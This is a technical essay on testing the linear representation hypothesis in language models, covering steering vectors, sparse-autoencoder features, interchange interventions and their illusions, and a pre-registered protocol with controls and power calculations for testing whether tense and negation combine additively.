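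| Remove the subspace (necessity) | The model loses this distinction and keeps its other abilities | Nothing changes, and the model has no other copy | Nothing changes but another copy may exist, or other abilities suffer too |
| Swap the subspace between two inputs (interchange) | The output follows the second input for this feature only | The swap does nothing, though swapping the whole activation works | The expected change, if the researcher chose the subspace for its effect |

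The comparison with the whole activation matters because the model may use a feature at another layer or token. If replacing the whole activation has no effect, the test was in the wrong place and provides little evidence about the subspace. Engels and colleagues made this comparison for the circle of weekdays.

Adding a vector to an activation can have the expected effect even if the feature never moves the activation in that direction. Suppose the output depends on the sum of two coordinates, and the feature changes only the first. Adding 1 to the second coordinate then has the same effect on the output as adding 1 to the first.

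To remove a subspace, a researcher has to decide what to put in its place. In the earlier example, the tense coordinate is 2 for the past and 0 for the present, so setting it to 0 turns every sentence into a present-tense one. Setting it to its average is more neutral. If the output stays the same, the model may still have used the feature, because other parts of the model can take over. Makelov and colleagues mention earlier work in which normally inactive components became active when researchers disabled others.

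Erasing a feature from the activation is also easier to demonstrate than controlling the output with it. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) reports that removing a linear subspace erased most of the information about verbal number and about some of the sentiments in restaurant reviews. It claims precise control over the generated word for at least one concept in two models.

Adding a vector and removing the line it spans can also test different claims. Arditi and colleagues computed one vector for a chat model's tendency to refuse requests. Adding it to activations and removing its line both changed the model's behaviour, and they presented both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. But the effect of adding a vector depends on its length, while the effect of removal depends only on the line. In discussing this study, Yao and colleagues accept both operations but object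 to treating them as tests of the same object.

A swap takes its values from a real text, so researchers don't have to choose a length or a neutral value. They score swaps by interchange accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the model gives the answer their hypothesis predicts. They often find the subspace with distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation to maximize this percentage (*Interpretability at Scale*, 2023).

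A swap can give a misleading result even if the additive claim is true. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that interchange accuracy assumes that different variables occupy separate parts of the activation. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and two texts differ by 1 in the second feature only. Swapping the part along (1, 0) should change nothing, but it moves the activation by 0.6, as though the first feature had changed. Superposition makes such overlaps likely, though usually smaller than in this example.

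### Three notions and one inner product

Park and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "linear representation". In the subspace notion, pairs of words that differ only in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", differ along a common direction. In the measurement notion, a linear probe can read the concept. In the intervention notion, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others. Park and colleagues prove that the three notions are closely related at a language model's final layer.

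The proof starts from the formula for the next word. The model has a vector λ(x) for the text so far and a vector γ(y) for each possible next word, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). When we compare two words, the constant of proportionality cancels:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the word vectors share a common direction for gender, γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) are both positive multiples of it. That direction therefore works as a linear probe for the log odds of "queen" against "king", and of "woman" against "man".

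Changing the gender alone requires a different vector. Suppose the direction from male to female is (1, 0) and the direction from English to French is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to λ(x) raises the log odds of a female word and of a French word by 1 each. Adding (1, −1) raises the log odds of a female word by 1 and leaves the log odds of a French word unchanged, because (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0.

The probe and the steering vector become the same vector if we measure angles differently. An inner product is a rule for computing angles and lengths, and any rule of the form uᵀMv works if M is symmetric and gives every nonzero vector a positive length. Park and colleagues want concepts that can vary independently to be at right angles. Gender and language can vary independently, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. In the example, the matrix M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) puts them at right angles.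 It also turns the gender probe (1, 0) into the gender steering vector (1, −1), and the language probe (1, 1) into (0, 1), which changes language without changing gender. Park and colleagues prove that such an M always converts probes into steering vectors, provided that there are enough independently varying concepts to span the space.

Training doesn't determine M, since we can transform all word vectors and compensate in the text vectors without changing any probability. Park and colleagues estimate M as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This estimate relies on the assumption that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing the value of one concept helps little in predicting the value of a separate one. The assumption still leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set all of these to 1 without a principled reason.

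*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. For 26 of them, the difference between the words in a pair lined up with the direction estimated from the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation from a thing to its part. The French-to-Spanish direction also separated Wikipedia passages in the two languages, while the gender direction did not. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding the gender vector changed it to "Queen" at a strength of 0.1 and to "queen" from 0.2 upwards.

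The finding that word pairs share a direction could most easily have failed, and it did fail for pairs of things and their parts. Once the direction exists, much of the rest follows from the formula for the next word. Most pairs of concepts were also nearly at right angles under M, but this is weak evidence. Lee and colleagues cite later findings that random concepts are also nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces, and that rescaling by the covariance can make random vectors nearly orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also argues that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not.

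The proof covers only the last layer because the log odds are a dot product of the activation with a fixed vector only at that layer. An earlier activation still has to pass through attention, MLPs and normalisation. Park and colleagues state that they don't address intermediate layers. There is also little doubt that the model uses these directions at the last layer, since pushing the activation along any direction that distinguishes two words changes their log odds in proportion to the size of the push. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method also requires binary concepts and pairs of single tokens. A feature like the Golden Gate Bridge has no obvious opposite to pair it with.

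### What a linear readout guarantees

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* presents a theorem that any feature a model decodes through a linear map occupies the same subspace in every context. The theorem seems to apply more broadly, because every attention head contains such a map.

The theorem covers only features for which some fixed vector w gives the same reading w · h whenever the feature has the same value. Two activations with the same feature value can then differ only at right angles to w, so the reading depends only on the component of h along w. The theorem therefore assumes that the feature is linearly readable in every context, and experiments have to test whether this is true.

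The theorem also doesn't imply that contributions add, because it fixes the direction from which the model reads a feature but not what else changes when the feature does. Suppose the model reads tense along w = (0, 0, 1), and the third coordinate is always 2 for the past and 0 for the present. Suppose also that changing the tense from present to past moves the first coordinate by 1 on Tuesdays and by −1 on Fridays. The reading is perfect and the same in every context, as the theorem requires, but the effect of tense on the embedding depends on the weekday.

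Nonlinear blocks limit the theorem further. Each neuron in an MLP starts with a linear reading of its input, but the MLP can combine several readings into something that no single one contains. In OthelloGPT, an MLP could compute a disc's colour from its ownership and whose turn it is, although no linear readout of those two contributions gives the colour. Attention heads also determine where to attend by multiplying one activation with another. The paper acknowledges that the theorem may not cover features that work through this routing.

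The paper's own experiment shows that features need not be linear when an MLP reads them. In it, a two-layer transformer learned to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual final matrix. The MLP reached about 95 percent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20 percent. The probe succeeded in exactly those training runs where the embeddings formed a circular pattern. Guessing among 97 answers would give about 1 percent, so some of the information was linearly readable. But every activation in the middle of an ordinary transformer also feeds into MLPs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that all the features there are linear.

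The paper derives one prediction that could fail. If "France" always has the same direction, then the activation for the word "France" should point towards activations for phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In four sets of classes, between 86 and 98 percent of the attention heads in Llama 3 8B gave outputs that aligned better with the right class than with the wrong ones. This is evidence that the direction is consistent across wordings, but the comparison involves no intervention, so it doesn't show that the model uses that direction.

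### Steering that works only sometimes

Steering is the most common test of use in middle layers, and its results are uneven. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied a method that averages the differences between activations that match a behaviour and those that don't, then adds this average to the residual stream. Earlier work had found that such a vector often helps on average but has no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, in individual cases. Braun tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

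Steering was more reliable when a behaviour's individual differences pointed in similar directions and when its matching and non-matching activations were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour.

If so, the differences disagree because the behaviour's contribution depends on the context, which would count against additivity. Unrelated variation could also make them disagree. If every difference is the same vector of length 1 plus unrelated changes of length 3, its cosine with the shared vector is only about 0.32, even though the behaviour's contribution never varies. Averaging the differences would then remove most of the unrelated changes and leave a vector that fits every context, so unrelated variation alone is a less natural explanation for unreliable steering. Only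 a test for interactions between behaviour and context can distinguish context dependence from unrelated variation.

Braun also compared steering vectors from seven types of training prompt. For the same behaviour, the vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. If the behaviour has a single direction of its own, at most one of these vectors can match it, so successful steering doesn't identify that direction.

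The uneven effects may also arise after the layer where the researcher intervenes. As in the earlier example with ReLU(x − 1), the same push can have different effects in different texts, and no effect in some. If a later neuron computes ReLU(s − 2), where s is its input from the activation, its output stays at 0 while s is below 2, so a push that raises s from 0.5 to 1.5 doesn't change it.

Because of flat regions, a small push that has no effect is poor evidence that a model ignores a feature. In this example, the gradient, which measures the effect of an infinitesimal push, is zero, though raising s by 2 has an effect. Hernandez and colleagues may have met a milder form of this problem, since the maps they derived from small changes underestimated the effect of large ones. For a null result to count as evidence that the model doesn't use a feature, the push should be as large as the difference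 between real activations with different values of that feature.

A coarse score can also make a region look flat. If a researcher records only the most likely next word, a push that doubles the odds of the second most likely word may not change the result.

### Steering without the matching feature

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether vectors that steer towards a concept also contain that concept's SAE feature. The study covered 950 concepts, four ways of making steering vectors and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, an open chat model from Google. If the vectors encode the concepts, decomposing them with an SAE should recover the matching features more often than chance. The top-20 recovery rate was at most 0.4 percent, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance after correction for multiple tests.

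Of the 950 concepts, 0.4 percent is about four. If the dictionary had 16,384 entries, choosing 20 at random for each concept would find the right entry for about one concept.

Shukla presents this as a test of the linear representation hypothesis, but the prediction also requires that the SAE have an entry along the concept's true direction, that the entry's label be right, and that the steering vector point the same way. A failure shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of these other assumptions is false.

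A recovery test may fail because of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE can miss nearly all the true directions in data that are exact sums of features, so a recovery test on such an SAE would fail even though the hypothesis is true by construction. An SAE is also trained to encode whole activations, while a steering vector is often a difference between activations. That difference may be too short to activate the right entry, or it may include a negative amount of an entry, which an SAE with a ReLU can't represent.

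Labels can also fail to predict the effects of steering, because researchers usually label an entry from the texts that activate it, not from what the model writes when steered with it. For example, steering with an entry that detects mentions of phishing may not make the model write about phishing.

Shukla's other findings point to the steering vectors. Vectors from an analytical formula seemed to align with the SAE, but mostly with its entries for formatting and syntax. The texts used to compute those vectors may have differed in layout as well as in concept. Vectors found by gradient training had the largest effects on behaviour and were nearly orthogonal to the concept's entries. This can happen even in a perfectly additive network. In the example with two coordinates that feed the same output, (0, 1) steers as well as (1, 0), and nothing in training for effect alone favours the direction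 that the feature occupies.

The result therefore weakens an argument for the hypothesis without refuting the hypothesis itself. Some of the supporting examples that Lee and colleagues list rest on successful steering, but steering can succeed with a vector that has little to do with the model's own representation of the concept. Steering with the SAE's own entry for a concept would be a useful check. If the decomposition failed to recover even that entry, the decomposition would be at fault.

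### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues show how a swap can succeed in a subspace that the model doesn't use. Their smallest example multiplies a number x by (1, 0, 1) to get the activation (x, 0, x), then takes the dot product with (0, 2, 1), which returns x. The first coordinate doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, but it would affect the output if it changed. The third carries x to the output.

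Suppose x = 1, and we replace part of its activation with the corresponding part for x = 5. If we swap the third coordinate, the output becomes 5, as expected. If we swap the part along (1, 1, 0), the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, even though the third coordinate, which normally carries the number, is still 1. This happens because the ignored first coordinate differs between the two inputs, and the swap adds half of that difference to the dormant second coordinate, which affects the output.

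This illusion can arise in MLPs because many dimensions of their hidden layers don't affect their output. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP maps 3,072 hidden numbers to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in a task where the model reads "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use it to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to play almost no part.

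Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They trained each so that swapping in its value from a sentence with the names reversed would make the model choose the wrong name. They then tested both directions on sentences with new names and wording. In the table, 0 percent means that the model's preference for the right name was unchanged, 100 percent means that it disappeared on average, and more than 100 percent means that it reversed.

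| Part swapped | Loss of preference | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but swapping it along one direction removed nearly half of that preference. Most of this reduction disappeared when the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output was excluded. The direction in the residual stream kept its effect without the part that doesn't affect the relevant later heads. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.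 Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion because information from earlier components can't bypass it at that token.

They found the same illusion with facts. Swapping one MLP direction could make a larger GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but swapping the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. They connect this to model editing, where small changes to an MLP's weights can replace a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it.

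*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". It applies the same check to the small example's third coordinate, which everyone agrees carries the number. Removing the ignored part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the check would dismiss a correct explanation.

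That result depends on the vector's length. The swap formula assumes a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 removes the loss and makes the output 5, whereas Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss worse. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also passes the rescaled check, because its remaining part points the same way. The check can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network because the output depends on only one direction. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output can depend on up to 768 directions.

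Wu and colleagues also argue that flipping 4.2 percent of answers amounts to finding nothing, since GPT-2 solves 91.6 percent of these problems. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a task and that three with an effect this large would together change the answer. Either way, the MLP direction fails the additive claim's requirement, because actually reversing the names barely changes what this MLP contributes to the answer, while swapping the direction changes it a lot.

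### Maps that fit any algorithm

A swap can also succeed because the search was too flexible. Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, so each variable of the proposed algorithm has to occupy a linear subspace. Some features may have a nonlinear code, so a researcher might want to allow any reversible function. They would transform the activation with that function, swap some of the new coordinates, and transform the result back.

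*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the function from activations to coordinates is unrestricted, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs give different activations and that the later layers can produce every output. Such a function can work like the lookup dictionary with one entry per text. Because each input has its own activation, the function can give that activation whatever coordinates the algorithm requires. After a swap, it can convert the new coordinates into an activation that produces the required answer.

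Sutter and colleagues used nonlinear maps to reach 100 percent interchange accuracy on the Mary and John task in language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. So a perfect score from such a map is no evidence that the model uses the proposed variables. The complexity of the required map is more informative, because simpler maps were enough as training progressed.

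Restricting the search to linear maps avoids this result but not every false success. Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and still found a single direction whose swap changed the model's answers, even more strongly than before. The restriction also makes failures ambiguous, because the model may not use the feature or may encode it nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be. A specific hypothesis about the computation can sometimes settle this. For the onion code, Csordás and colleagues used one to build a nonlinear probe that could only remove one symbol at a time.

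## How to design a test that can fail

No score could have counted against the additive claim with maps as flexible as those of Sutter and colleagues. A test is worth running only if the claim and its rivals predict different results, and the researcher has to ensure this in advance.

### What to prepare

Before running anything, a researcher needs:

- access to the model's activations as well as its text output;
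- inputs that vary one feature at a time, so that a difference between two activations has only one possible cause;
- evidence that the model knows the feature, because a missing feature says nothing about how features combine;
- a rival hypothesis that predicts a different result;
- a null model, to show how often the method finds an effect that isn't there;
- a planted case, to show how often the method misses an effect that is there;
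- a threshold, written down and dated before anyone sees the results.

### Tense and negation in one layer

The following protocol tests whether the contributions of tense and negation add after block 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where activations have 2,304 dimensions. Its thresholds are reasonable choices, not established standards.

The test can start with 4,000 different sentences like "The bridge is open." Each sentence has four versions, made by changing "is" to "was", inserting "not", doing both, or doing neither. Each change uses the same words whether or not the other is made. "The committee approved the plan" would be a worse choice because negating it moves the past tense from "approved" to "did", and this difference in wording could look like an interaction between tense and negation. The test uses the activation recorded at the final full stop, which all four versions share.

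The next step is to check that the model can use both features, tense and negation. After a past-tense sentence followed by "The road", it should assign a higher probability to "was" than to "is". After "The bridge is not open. It is", it should assign a higher probability to "closed" than to "open". If it fails on more than 10 percent of such prompts, the test needs different features. Linear probes for tense and for negation should also each reach 95 percent accuracy, which shows that the activation contains both.

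Splitting the data by sentence keeps all versions of a sentence in the same set. Of the 4,000 sentences, 3,000 are for training, 560 are for choosing settings, and the other 440 stay unused until the end.

The claim is that the interaction is at most 20 percent as long as the smaller of the two features' contributions, measured in the model's own coordinates. A feature's contribution here means its average effect over both values of the other feature. The rival hypothesis is a joint code with one vector for each of the four combinations of feature values. If these vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the interaction is twice as long as either contribution.

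The first measurement uses the four-cell test. We compute the interaction for each training sentence, average the results over each half of these sentences, and take the dot product of the two averages, which estimates the interaction's squared length. We estimate the squared lengths of the two contributions the same way, then divide the interaction's length by the smaller contribution's length. If the squared lengths are 0.6 and 25, the ratio is √(0.6/25), or about 0.15. If noise makes the interaction's estimate negative, we count the ratio as zero. To get a range for the true ratio, we redraw the sentences in each half at random, with replacement, and recompute the ratio. We do this 1,000 times and take the middle 90 percent of the results.

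The second measurement is the accuracy of a linear probe for the XOR of the two features, trained on all versions of the training sentences. The accuracy can't exceed 75 percent if the contributions add and the scatter is the same in all four cells.

### Why the probe needs 440 sentences

If the contributions interact and the probe's true accuracy is 80 percent, how many test items does a researcher need to distinguish that from 75 percent?

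With a true accuracy of p, the score on n independent items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For one-sided significance at the 5 percent level, the score has to be 1.645 standard errors above 75 percent. To reach that threshold 80 percent of the time (a power of 80 percent), the expected score has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher. The gap of 0.05 has to cover both distances:

0.05 = 1.645 √(0.75 × 0.25 / n) + 0.842 √(0.80 × 0.20 / n)

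Solving for n gives

√n = (1.645 × 0.433 + 0.842 × 0.400) / 0.05 ≈ 20.98

n ≈ 440

This formula approximates the number of correct answers with a bell curve. An exact calculation for 440 items puts the threshold at 346 correct answers, or 78.6 percent, with a power of 78 percent. The required number of items depends strongly on the gap. A true accuracy of 85 percent would need only about 103, and 77 percent about 2,840.

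The four versions of a sentence aren't independent, because a probe that gets one wrong is more likely to get the others wrong. If the correlation between versions is 0.5, 440 items made from 110 sentences are equivalent to only 440/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 176 independent ones. The researcher should therefore use one version of each sealed sentence, with 110 sentences in each cell.

A very large sample can make an interaction statistically significant even when it is too small to matter. With 44,000 items, for example, a score of 75.4 percent is significantly above 75 percent. The protocol therefore also limits the size of the interaction.

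The researcher also has to choose the layer in advance. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and 26 independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false alarm 74 percent of the time.

### The controls

Training the probe to predict random labels can reveal a leak between the training and test data. Each sentence gets one random label, the same for all four versions. The probe should get about half of the sealed sentences right, because none of them occurs in the training data. A score of 238 or more out of 440 suggests that near-copies of some sentences are in both sets.

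Subtracting the average interaction from the activations of all negated past-tense sentences gives a null model, in which the averages add exactly but the scatter around them is unchanged. If an XOR probe trained on this null model gets 346 or more sentences right, the scatter differs between combinations of negation and tense, and a high score on the original activations isn't evidence that the averages interact.

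The experimenter can also add an artificial interaction to the altered copy. This means adding a vector 40 percent as long as the smaller contribution to the same negated past-tense activations, then repeating the first measurement. The range should lie entirely above 0.2 in at least eight of ten attempts, each with a different vector. These vectors should come from directions in which activations vary a lot, because effects are easier to detect in directions with little variation.

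The XOR probe needs a much larger planted interaction. A cell's distance is the gap between its average score and the probe's threshold, in standard deviations of the noise, and is positive if the average is on the correct side. If the contributions add, the four distances sum to zero. If the noise is equal in all directions, an interaction D standard deviations long can raise the sum to at most D. An accuracy of 80 percent requires a distance of 0.84 in each cell, so D has to be about 3.4. Below about 2.7, the probe can't beat 75 percent. The interaction planted for the probe should be twice as long as the smaller contribution, which is roughly what the joint code predicts. If the probe still gets fewer than 346 right in most attempts, a low score on the original activations isn't evidence that the contributions add.

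A small nonlinear probe, such as an MLP, can test whether the linear probe failed because it is linear. An MLP can compute the XOR of two separately readable features, so it should reach 90 percent on the original activations. If it doesn't, there may be too little training data. Success wouldn't show that the model combines the features, because the MLP may have combined them itself.

Nonlinear probes can also memorise words. To measure this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, which give every word a random label that stays the same in training and testing. A probe can solve such a task only by memorising the labels, so the researcher compares its accuracy on the real and control tasks. In the tense and negation data, every sentence occurs with both answers, so memorising words doesn't help. The control matters more for a feature such as sentiment, which a few words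 can almost determine.

If all the controls pass, the conclusion follows from the two measurements:

| Range of the ratio | XOR probe, of 440 | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entirely above 0.2 | Any score | The claim is false for these features, this layer and these sentences |
| Entirely below 0.2 | 346 or more | The contributions don't add exactly, but the claim survives |
| Entirely below 0.2 | 345 or fewer | The claim survives |
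| Includes 0.2 | Any score | No conclusion without more sentences |

### Rejecting a null hypothesis is not confirmation

A significance test compares the data with one model of how they would look without the claimed structure. Rejecting that model doesn't show which alternative is right. For example, *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) treats SAE features as a cloud of points and reports that the cloud's variances along different axes follow a power law, which is steepest in the middle layers. This rules out a Gaussian cloud that is equally wide in every direction, but a Gaussian cloud stretched by the right amount along each axis would have the same variances without containing any features. Lee and colleagues cite this work as an example of how little such a test can show about the linear representation hypothesis.

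Comparing results with those from shuffled labels also does little to distinguish addition from a partly joint code. Suppose a test gives a significant result 95 percent of the time if contributions add, 90 percent of the time under a partly joint code, and 5 percent of the time if the labels are unrelated to the activations. A significant result then multiplies the odds of addition over unrelated labels by 19, but the odds of addition over a partly joint code by only 1.06. To distinguish addition from that code, the researcher needs to measure something that differs between them, such as the size of the interaction.

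Sometimes even random data show the claimed structure. Work that extended Park and colleagues' method to hierarchies of concepts reported that the vector for a category, such as "animal", is perpendicular to the step from it to a subcategory, such as "mammal". In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on a set of emotion words and on a set of five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated objects. They found the same right angles in both sets, and also in an untrained model's word vectors. The vectors for joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

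The method rescales the word vectors by their covariance, which tends to make them perpendicular to one another. Suppose there are only six words, and rescaling turns their vectors into perpendicular ones of length 1. Put any three of them in an invented category, and let the category's vector be their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). The step from the category to its first word is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0). The dot product of the two is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the category is perpendicular to the step whichever words it contains. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the words' vectors in a similar example, but this particular relation holds only for the average.)

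Real vocabularies have many more words than the model has dimensions, so the angles are only approximately 90 degrees. In the 2,048-dimensional model that Golechha and colleagues studied, random vectors typically have cosines of about 0.022, so near-orthogonality is evidence of learned structure only if the cosines are clearly smaller than that. A researcher can check this by running the same analysis on nonsense categories and on an untrained network.

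### Counterexamples to "reasoning" features

Several studies claim to have found SAE entries for reasoning by looking for entries that are much more active on worked solutions than on other text. But worked solutions also contain characteristic words such as "wait" and "therefore". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for counterexamples to such claims. From each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 entries that best separated reasoning from other text.

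Researchers first inserted a few of the words that most activated an entry into ordinary web text. They classed the entry as at least weakly driven by those words if its average activation rose significantly, by at least 0.2 standard deviations. Between 45 and 90 percent of the entries met this threshold, depending on the combination.

For the remaining entries, Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed an explanation of what each entry detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that fits the proposed pattern but contains no reasoning. It counted if it activated the entry at more than half of the highest level seen on the original reasoning texts. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning text, which counted if the activation stayed below 5 percent of that level. The search ended after ten rounds, or earlier if Gemini had produced three counterexamples of each kind that counted.

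Ma and colleagues examined 248 entries in this way and judged that none was a genuine reasoning feature. They classed 236 as confounds with high confidence. Many of the entries responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

An entry could have passed this test by staying active on paraphrases and inactive on text that only sounded like reasoning. But the main experiments have no positive control, such as an artificial entry built to track reasoning, so we don't know how often a genuine feature would pass. Gemini also wrote the counterexamples and then made the final classification, and it is partly a matter of judgement whether a text that begins "Let's break down" contains no reasoning.

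The result counts against the labels of individual entries, not against the additive claim. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could be spread over many entries or represented nonlinearly. They also prove that a sparse code can keep a cue and lose most of what accompanies it. In their simplified model, an activation consists of a cue along one direction and a random part, with an average squared length of b², spread evenly over m other directions. An SAE-style penalty of λ shortens the cue only slightly, as it does any single active entry. Of the random part's squared length, the code retains on average at most a share of

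√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

With b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the code retains at most 48 percent of the random part if m is 100, and at most 0.3 percent if m is 900. If reasoning were a single feature that needed 900 dimensions, it would be a counterexample to the claim that features occupy small subspaces, but an SAE with these settings would discard almost all the evidence.

### Predictions published in advance

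In May 2026, a researcher working with small transformers put predictions in a public, time-stamped repository before training the models. The hypothesis was that the residual stream contains a feature if and only if predicting the next token requires it. To test for a feature, the researcher trained probes on the trained network and on an untrained one. The researcher would count the feature as absent if the difference in accuracy was at most 0.10.

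The first test used paths through mazes of 8 by 8 cells. Predicting a late step requires the current cell and the goal but not the starting cell, so the starting cell should have been absent from the embeddings. The prediction failed because the probe identified the starting cell 20 percent of the time in the trained network and 5 percent of the time in the untrained one, a difference of 15.2 percentage points.

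The researcher then weakened the hypothesis to say that features are encoded mainly because they are useful, but that attention also copies input tokens forward whether or not they are useful. For web-server logs, this version predicted that the network would encode the size of the first request, which attention can copy, but not a running count of large responses, which the network would have to compute and doesn't need. The first prediction was right, with a difference of 0.168, but the second was wrong, with a difference of 0.29. Because the count rises with position in the log, the researcher also controlled for position, and the difference was still 0.22.

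After this, the researcher dropped the general claim that usefulness determines what a network encodes and kept only the claim about copying. The researcher also counts a third failure, in the opposite direction, because the maze network did not encode a distance that it should have.

The first revision was legitimate because it left the failed prediction on record and led to new predictions about different data, one of which failed. Raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.20 after seeing the maze result would not have been legitimate. The control for position was added after the result, which would be suspicious if it had made the prediction succeed, but the prediction failed with or without the control.

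The surviving claim has less support than its record suggests. Attention and the residual stream let almost any transformer carry early tokens forward, so correctly predicting that one will do so rules out little. The researcher gave the claim a 40 percent chance of surviving the next serious test. The evidence that the maze network had learned the task is also weak, because no one checked whether its predicted steps were legal.

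### Finding out what failed

If a prediction fails, either the claim or another assumption behind the test is false. The table lists the possible causes in a sensible order for checking them.

| Possible cause | How to check | Earlier example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool | Try it on a planted case | Some SAEs missed nearly all the true directions in exact sums of features |
| The data | Repeat the test on other texts with the same features | GloVe's analogy score fell from 75 percent to below 30 on a larger collection |
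| The feature definition | Choose new labels from the text and test a new prediction | "Mine" and "yours" worked in OthelloGPT where "black" and "white" had failed |
| The claim | See whether the failure remains after the other checks | In small GRUs, the search for separate subspaces failed although a similar search worked in control networks |

Suppose the ratio for tense and negation is 0.6. If the method gives about 0 for the null model and about 0.4 for the planted interaction, it is probably working. The researcher could then repeat the test with "are" and "were". If the ratio fell to 0.1, the original sentences probably caused the high ratio, and the claim would need to specify which sentences it covers.

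If the ratio stayed at 0.6, the feature definition might be wrong. We can infer whether the bridge is open now from "The bridge is open" and "The bridge is not open", but not from the two past-tense versions. The model may therefore have a third feature, the bridge's current state, with the values "open", "not open" and "unknown". Inserting "not" would change this feature in the present tense but not in the past, which would look like an interaction between tense and negation.

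Adding the third feature would make the formula fit the four averages perfectly, so the researcher needs a prediction about new sentences. Like the past-tense sentences, "The bridge will be open" doesn't reveal the bridge's current state, so inserting "not" should move its activation by the same vector as in the past tense. If the shift matches, the original definition was incomplete, and the contributions may still add. If it doesn't, the new label has also failed, and the additive claim becomes the most likely source of the error.
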